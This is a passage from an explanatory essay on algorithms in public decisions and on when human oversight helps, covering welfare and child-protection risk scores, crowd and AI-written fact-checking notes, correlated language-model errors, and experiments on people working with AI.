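The designers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants who had not warranted investigation. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data, and the measured gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that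 the correction had widened a gap for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, so its bias resembled the caseworkers'. It was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed checking. It also flagged more people, probably because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants and recipients. Raising the cut-off could have fixed the excess flags, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias reversed.

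Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the applicants, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean wrongly flagging about 88 women and 72 men. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Accounts also differ on whether the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible.

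Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because he thought an algorithm with such bias would be very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, and one of its data scientists objected that the city was returning to caseworkers whom its own tests had shown to be biased. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the model from the start, but its members had long considered the existing process discriminatory too.

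Stopping use of the model was reasonable even when compared with relying on caseworkers, because the model led to more investigations without finding errors much more reliably. But the decision left the caseworkers' bias in place, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### A hotline where workers keep the decision

In child protection, failing to act can be as harmful as acting wrongly. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) finds that most California children confirmed as victims of maltreatment for the first time had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated. Agencies cannot visit every family, so they have to choose which reports to investigate.

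At the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to investigate a report. Since August 2016 the worker has usually seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records by a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be placed in care outside the home or reported again, and displays the highest score for the family. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

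Workers took some account of the tool. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but the share they investigated among cases that the model rated as mandatory rose from 58% to 71%. A technical fault then created a natural test of their judgement, because some database queries wrongly returned zeros and the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

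Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored families they investigated turned out to need services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

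Workers still investigated most of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, which may partly reflect automation bias. They may also have had other reasons to investigate, since a family just below the cut-off is still high-risk. In addition, some records had changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores, for example because the county had identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered that information, the worker would appear to have spotted a risk that nobody yet knew about. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to affect the scores less than the fault did.

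### Racial gaps with and without discretion

A separate team led by Hao-Fei Cheng estimated what the county would have decided if it had followed the score alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculation with better data from the county. Following the score alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

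As in the Dane County bail trial, the two decision-makers were not equally strict. Following the score alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, considerably more than the workers did. A higher cut-off might have narrowed the gap between Black and white children, but probably not to the workers' level. The mandatory label covered only 26% of children, but it still covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

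Workers with the tool did not narrow the racial gap in investigations much compared with workers without it. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. After it was introduced, workers' discretion mainly kept the score from widening that gap. Critics cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argue that the records the tool uses reflect years of heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions, so the score builds on earlier human bias.

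A smaller racial gap also does not prove that workers make fewer errors. In Cheng's original analysis, the score alone was right about 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right about 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score was right about 48.4% and the workers about 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The comparison would be flawed even with perfect data, because the outcomes used to judge accuracy, such as removal from home, partly depend on whether the county investigates.

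### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records to measure what happened to children. They ran a randomised trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers discuss new reports each weekday and must agree on what to do. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these cases and were free to ignore it.

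In the trial of 4,681 children, those whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 3.4 fewer per 100 children. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from 43% fewer to 2% more, so this result alone could be due to chance. An index combining six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group, which was just statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six types in advance but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of the visits gave a weaker result.

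Two other checks suggest the effect is real. All six types of visit became less common with the score. The score was temporarily unavailable in about a tenth of the cases assigned to have it, and those children did no better than children in the comparison group. But the trial found no significant change in how often people reported the children again or how many entered foster care. A similar trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues at another agency, disrupted by the pandemic, was too small to detect effects on children.

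The teams did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring children more often, even though high scores did predict harm. One explanation is that the children at highest risk are not always the ones another investigation would help most. In the Colorado county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of harm that an investigation would lower to 38%, and another has a 15% risk that it would lower to 5%. Investigating the second child would prevent five times as much harm, but ranking by risk would put the first child ahead.

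The score also summarised family history that workers would otherwise have had to search for. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score paid more attention to family structure and to what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done. They used simulation for this comparison because a trial arm without human decisions was neither legal nor practical.

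In Colorado, the score seems to have reduced workers' racial bias, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny, where workers seem to have reduced the score's bias. Without the score, the Colorado teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average risk score than another child with a similar score. With it, the two rates were similar. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

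### Information, authority and appeals

The child-protection workers had information that the algorithm lacked. Allegheny's call workers had heard the allegation and could look up the correct records when the score was wrong. Colorado's score did not include the current allegation. A second check adds most when its errors differ from the first one's, as with two readers of a mammogram. Michigan's investigators could add little if they judged claimants from the same quarterly wage totals that the computer used.

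Workers also need time to use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers in Allegheny had time to inspect the records and had made decisions before the tool existed. New workers who have always had a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong. The time need not be long. Child-protection workers often have only minutes per report, and in Colorado the score seems to have helped teams spend those minutes on the current allegation.

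Workers in both counties could depart from the score, although in Allegheny they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study used similar freedom badly, so discretion alone does not explain the counties' better results. Being able to decide a single case also does not let a worker change a bad rule. A Michigan investigator who doubted one finding could have rejected it, but wage averaging would have kept producing others. MiDAS alone made about 1,800 fraud findings a month, and roughly 1,550 of them later proved wrong.

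Appeals could have caught these errors, but Michigan made appealing difficult. MiDAS sent questionnaires to an online mailbox that people might have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to reply. It then sent a letter accusing them of fraud, and after a 30-day appeal period the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The state auditor found that inadequate notice had prevented people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

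Only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. But appeals resolved just 4,955 cases from the period, while the later review reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed. People who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024).

Winning an appeal may also correct only one case. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, describes how Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it until November 2019. That was about three years after heavy public criticism began, although the government could have stopped averaging for everyone at once, much as Waymo repaired its whole fleet.

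Appeals help only people who know that an agency has acted against them. When the Colorado county decides not to investigate, the family often never learns that anyone made a report. A child whom the team wrongly leaves at risk therefore has no decision to appeal, and the county may not get another chance to correct the mistake until someone calls the hotline again.

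## Crowds as checkers: fact-checking and labelling

In an appeal, one more person or panel reviews a decision. An alternative is to ask many people from the start and combine their answers. Social media companies check some posts this way because their users publish far more than professional fact-checkers could read. Technology companies also pay crowds to label the photographs and sentences used to train algorithms. Most people in these crowds are amateurs who each make more mistakes than an expert, but their combined answer can be better than the expert's.

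### Majority votes and shared bias

Suppose that five people judge whether a claim is true, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², since there are 10 ways to pick three people out of five. The other cases work the same way:

0.309 (three right) + 0.360 (four right) + 0.168 (five right) = 0.837

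The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, more often than a single expert who is right 80% of the time. A majority of 25 such people would be right 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785.

The same arithmetic works against a group whose members share a bias. If a misleading photograph gives each person only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five people is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of 25 is right 15% of the time, so asking one person would be better than asking many.

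People's average accuracy does not show which of these situations a crowd is in. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of claims and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average that is still 70%. A majority of five would be right about 79% of the time. A majority of many thousands would be right on nearly all of the first set of claims and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it would be right only 75% of the time.

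### Weighting the judges

Counting every vote equally wastes information if some judges are better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's reliability without an answer key. It works in four steps:

1. Take the most common answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each judge's answers with the provisional ones to estimate that judge's error rates, keeping false positives and false negatives separate.
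3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving reliable judges more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, a judge who is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is true, gets a weight of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A judge who guesses at random therefore gets a weight of zero. Suppose four judges are right 60% of the time and a fifth is right 90% of the time. The four have weights of 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, and the fifth has a weight of 2.20, so the fifth outvotes the other four. The weighted answer is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

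The method assumes that, for a given true answer, judges' mistakes are unrelated. If four of the five share a misconception, the method treats their agreement as accuracy and gives a lower rating to the one judge who is right. A company can guard against this by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows.

### Lay people and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested how many lay people it takes to match professional fact-checkers. Facebook's software had picked out the study's 207 news articles for checking, for example because they looked false or were spreading widely. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each read only the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated their accuracy. Half of these people also saw the publisher's name.

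The professionals often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different verdict on 8.7%. When they rated accuracy on a numerical scale, the average correlation between two professionals was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

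Ratings from politically balanced groups of eight lay people who saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average rating. For groups of 12 who did not see the name, the correlation was 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62. With 22 people who saw the name, the correlation rose to 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62.

This comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because averaging three professionals' ratings removes some of their noise, so anyone will agree more closely with the average than with a single professional. If the three were interchangeable, a fourth professional's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average (0.62 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.62) ÷ 3)). The groups of 22 came close to that, even though their members had done no research.

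Large groups' ratings separated true articles from the rest better when the professionals were unanimous (AUC of 0.90 to 0.92) than when they disagreed (0.74 to 0.78). Some of the articles that divided the professionals may have no single correct verdict, so the lower AUC does not necessarily mean that the crowd was wrong.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

Allen and colleagues chose who rated each article, which makes it hard for an organised group to flood the ratings. X (formerly Twitter) relies on volunteers who choose what to rate. In its Community Notes system, launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If a simple vote determined which notes were shown, the political side with more raters would decide what everyone saw.

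X therefore displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method they developed at Twitter. A computer predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the particular rater is. *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The computer infers viewpoints from past ratings, without using data on anyone's politics, but the resulting scale runs roughly from left to right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's score, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. In 2022 a note needed a score of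 at least 0.40.

The algorithm chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms, but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint or slant. Attributing approval to a shared viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than attributing it to the note's quality.

For example, suppose μ is 0.3, the raters are neither lenient nor strict, and each has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. If 90% of the raters on each side find a note helpful, its score is about 0.52 and X displays it. If the same 90% approval comes only from raters at +0.5, the score is about 0.25 and the note stays hidden. With a penalty of 0.15 on every term, the one-sided note would have scored 0.43 and X would have displayed it.

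The computer then removes raters whose early ratings differed too often from the provisional results, and recalculates the scores. Together with a similar filter for people who write poor notes, this removed about half of the raters. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a minority who are right can lose their influence. The scores also measure agreement rather than truth, so a misconception shared by both sides can still pass.

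Twitter previously displayed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by that rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new method. In a later survey, the new method's notes made people 26% less likely to agree. The later figure is probably more reliable, because Wojcik and colleagues had used the December survey to choose the method.

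### Accurate notes that arrive late

Limited evidence suggests that Community Notes are accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X, but outside researchers conducted the study. There is plenty of published research to cite on COVID-19 and vaccines, so notes about breaking news may be less accurate.

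Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had been spreading in the same way but never received one. Posts with notes got 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison after the note appeared, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole life. This implies that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have attracted without a note came before the note appeared.

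Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and found a larger reduction, 62.0%, in the hours after a note appeared. The median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts received half of their reposts within 6.25 hours on average. Only 10.1% of proposed notes were ever displayed.

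Both studies compare posts that displayed notes with posts that didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how they spread. X avoided this problem in an earlier randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues report. People who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading posts.

### Notes written by AI and rated by people

Language models can write notes faster than volunteers, and X has let outside developers connect AI note-writers since September 2025. People still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a variant in which volunteers also suggest changes to an AI draft and the model revises it.

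X's own team runs the largest AI writer. As Miller and colleagues describe it, one model predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note. Language models research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. The program then tracks the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, which saves volunteers' time. In four weeks of June 2026, it took in about 683,000 posts from its largest feed and submitted notes on about 9,000 of them. Of those 9,000 posts, 946 received a displayed note.

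Across all its feeds, this program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, but used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. The daily number of displayed notes, from people and AI combined, rose by 86% in about a year. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so people and AI writers largely covered different posts.

It is less clear whether AI notes are better than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers can work only on posts that users have already questioned, and they cannot submit notes that defend a post as accurate, as about 18% of human notes do.

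Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a closer comparison by testing their own AI writer against human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of their AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), which lowers a note's score. Individual raters preferred the AI notes, with an advantage of about 10 percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning raters.

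All three comparisons rely on volunteers' ratings, not an independent check of the facts. X also trains its writer on what people have found helpful. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, this training will not teach the writer to avoid it, and raters will probably miss it again.

Relying on a few programs increases this risk. According to Indicator, a publication that analysed X's data, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In an earlier count in the Columbia Journalism Review, the share of eight AI accounts was 5% to 10%.

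### When the two sides will not agree

A larger supply of notes has not solved the coverage problem on divisive subjects. In October 2026, more than a year after AI writers joined, the watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts that spread false claims about the American midterm elections. Only 13 of them (6.9%) carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post that presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Texas as proof of fraud had gone over seven months without a note. NewsGuard looked only for claims it had already debunked, so the figure covers known election falsehoods, not everything on X.

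In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the builder of an AI writer for election claims describes the response to a false story that a politician had been in a mental institution. People and programs proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, but only about 2% had reached helpful status when the builder checked. The essay also cites a study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which concluded that the consensus rule itself makes it hard to display corrections on polarising subjects.

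Volunteers' choices about what to rate can make this worse. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the method suppressed only about 1.3% of good notes when every volunteer rated every note. It suppressed more good notes, and let more bad ones through, when volunteers preferred to rate notes that shared their bias.

The system misses many false claims partly because Wojcik and colleagues chose to put more weight on avoiding false positives (displaying bad notes) than false negatives (missing good ones), since a bad note would damage the system's reputation. Lowering the threshold for displaying notes would result in more corrections, but also more notes that only one side accepts.

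### Can several algorithms form a crowd?

Waiting for volunteers to agree takes time, so a company might prefer to let several language models vote. If five models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five get the same 6% of questions wrong, and the rest of their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. That is still better than one model's 10%, but it is less than half the improvement that voting would bring if all the errors were unrelated.

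In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. One set of results covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

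These rates matter for voting, although they do not measure how often two models fail on the same question. If three of five models are wrong, the correct answer still wins with two votes when the three give different answers, but it loses when all three give the same one.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. No weighting of the models' votes could have produced the right answers to these questions, although some of the answer keys may have been wrong.

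Models are also less reliable at checking each other's work when they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers counted as right when they matched the marking model's own. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer errors, but the pattern Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect the remaining errors to be less alike.

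### Many firms using one algorithm

The same problem can arise when firms don't intend to form a crowd. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a more accurate algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions if everyone adopts it.

For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. A shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each firm's own recruiters are less accurate, ranking the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%, but one firm's errors are unrelated to the other's.

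If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good applicant whenever she is in the algorithm's top two, which is 80% of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that picks first hires her 50% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiters make a fresh judgement and prefer her to the remaining weak applicant 65% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 82.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65).

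When both firms use the algorithm, each has a 40% chance of hiring the good applicant. If one firm went back to its recruiters while the other kept the algorithm, its chance would fall to 38%, so neither has a reason to switch. Each firm's choice is sensible, but together they hire slightly worse people.

The loss in this example is small, and more recent theory suggests this may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this kind can lose, and concludes that the risk does not seem serious. Whether this holds in other models of monoculture remains open. Hedden and Raghavan's later defence of shared algorithms concerned how many applicants end up without a job, so it does not settle whether firms hire the best applicants.

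Using different models may not restore much independence. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this overlap in rejections is appropriate, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere, but the models' shared errors also exclude some suitable people.

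### Choosing who checks what

No study has tested a crowd, professionals, an algorithm and a mixture of these on the same claims, so the choice depends on where each tends to fail. A crowd is likely to err least when most people can recognise the right answer from the material they are shown and are biased in different directions. This is usually true of labelling ordinary photographs and judging headlines on which fact-checkers would be unanimous. A balanced group that a company selects is safer than volunteers who choose their own cases.

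Professionals have the advantage when checking a claim requires facts that are not yet public. If a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, a thousand viewers have no better evidence than one, but a reporter can call the election office. Asking more than one professional is worthwhile, because the three in Allen and colleagues' study often disagreed.

AI writers also depend on this work. The builder of the election program found that many official websites block automated visitors, so the program often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. R Street Institute found that AI notes frequently cited news agencies and professional fact-checkers. Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and is testing notes as a replacement in Latin America, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’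 to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. If such programmes close, crowds and algorithms may lose some of the sources they rely on.

For social media, the most promising approach is to have algorithms find posts and draft corrections, have people with different views rate them, and send harmful claims that the raters can't agree on to professionals. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased, so using professionals would lose some of the trust that the consensus rule earns. That loss is easier to justify for a false claim about when the polls close than for a dispute over economic policy, because a correction that appears after election day is too late for anyone who missed the chance to vote.

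## When human oversight reduces error

In most of the settings described so far, a person could check an algorithm's output and change it. This arrangement, known as human oversight, can lower the error rate, but it can also raise it, because the person may change an output that was right. Lawmakers like human oversight because it seems to add a safeguard without giving up the algorithm's accuracy.

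### The override test

Suppose an algorithm errs on a share *e* of cases. The overseer corrects a share *d* of those errors, so a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases stays wrong. She also spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The new error rate is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing both sides by *ef* gives the test for useful oversight:

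*d* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The test gets harder as the algorithm gets better:

| Algorithm's error rate | *d* ÷ *f* must exceed | If she corrects half of the errors, she must spoil fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 8 correct outputs |
| 5% | 19 | 1 in 38 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 198 |

An overseer who improves on a mediocre algorithm can start to make decisions worse when the vendor releases a better version, even if she works just as well as before.

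In yes-or-no decisions, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so the test is whether more than half of her overrides are right. An overseer who ignores the algorithm's output and decides every case herself passes only if she is more accurate than the algorithm. (If she is right with probability *p* on every case, then *d* is *p* and *f* is 1 − *p*, and the test becomes *p* > 1 − *e*.) A less accurate overseer can pass only by overriding selectively, for example when she knows something that the algorithm does not.

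Some errors are worse than others. If the errors she corrects do an average harm of *C*, and those she creates do an average harm of *K*, oversight reduces harm when:

*d* ÷ *f* > ((1 − *e*) ÷ *e*) × (*K* ÷ *C*)

Suppose an algorithm errs on 5% of cases, and missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer who catches missed diseases but adds some false alarms reduces the overall harm if they are more than 1.9 times as likely to override a wrong result as a correct one. That ratio must exceed 190 for an overseer who removes false alarms but sometimes dismisses a real disease.

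The earlier cases give mixed results:

- About 90% of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city failed the test when compared with the score at the same release rate.
- The judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the recommendations would have, though probably because their cut-off was so strict.
- The London screening panels removed about 25 of the program's false alarms for every cancer they dismissed, so they reduced harm if a missed cancer is less than 25 times as bad as a needless recall.
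- Managers who often overruled the hiring test probably failed, because their recruits left sooner.
- Allegheny's call workers caught some scores that a technical fault had distorted, but the data cannot show whether their overrides did more good than harm overall.
- Michigan's review covered only the accusations that investigators let stand, so it reveals neither *d* nor *f*.

### Experiments on people working with AI

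In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The tasks ranged widely, so the researchers put all the results on one scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Across 370 comparisons, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

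That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and people with the AI reached 69%, so they must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result supports this, since people who relied only on their own answers would have stayed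 at 81%.

The comparison with the better performer is demanding because the researchers identified that performer in each experiment after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro observes that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and she recommends randomised experiments to compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

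Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using an almost entirely different set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, the results closely match the earlier ones, which people compiled by hand, and this makes a large error less likely.

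Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think these averages underestimate what people could do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people could hardly learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

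Explanations of the AI's reasoning seemed to help only alongside feedback. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No experiment had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

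If feedback does matter, many real overseers get too little of it, because selective labels hide many of their mistakes from them as well as from researchers.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

One of the main reasons European law requires human oversight is to prevent discrimination, and researchers at the European Commission tested whether it does. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 Italians and Germans do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries to choose between pairs of these people as job or loan applicants. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

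The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "generic" algorithm, or with a "fair" one. The fair algorithm ignored sex and nationality, while the generic one used them and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals about this difference and warned them that relying on the generic algorithm might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both algorithms equally often. Those working without an algorithm slightly favoured women. The generic algorithm led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair algorithm removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality, because professionals still tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

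Participants often overrode the algorithms. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than the person. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either algorithm every time, so their overrides made their choices worse, as measured by applicants' performance. They also did not aim their overrides at the discriminatory advice.

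The professionals had a financial reason not to resist the generic algorithm. It predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%, though the researchers did not test either on a separate group of applicants). In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Real employers also reward staff for good hires, so telling an overseer to watch for discrimination may achieve little unless the employer makes clear when to accept a less profitable choice.

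### Can human noise soften an algorithm's bias?

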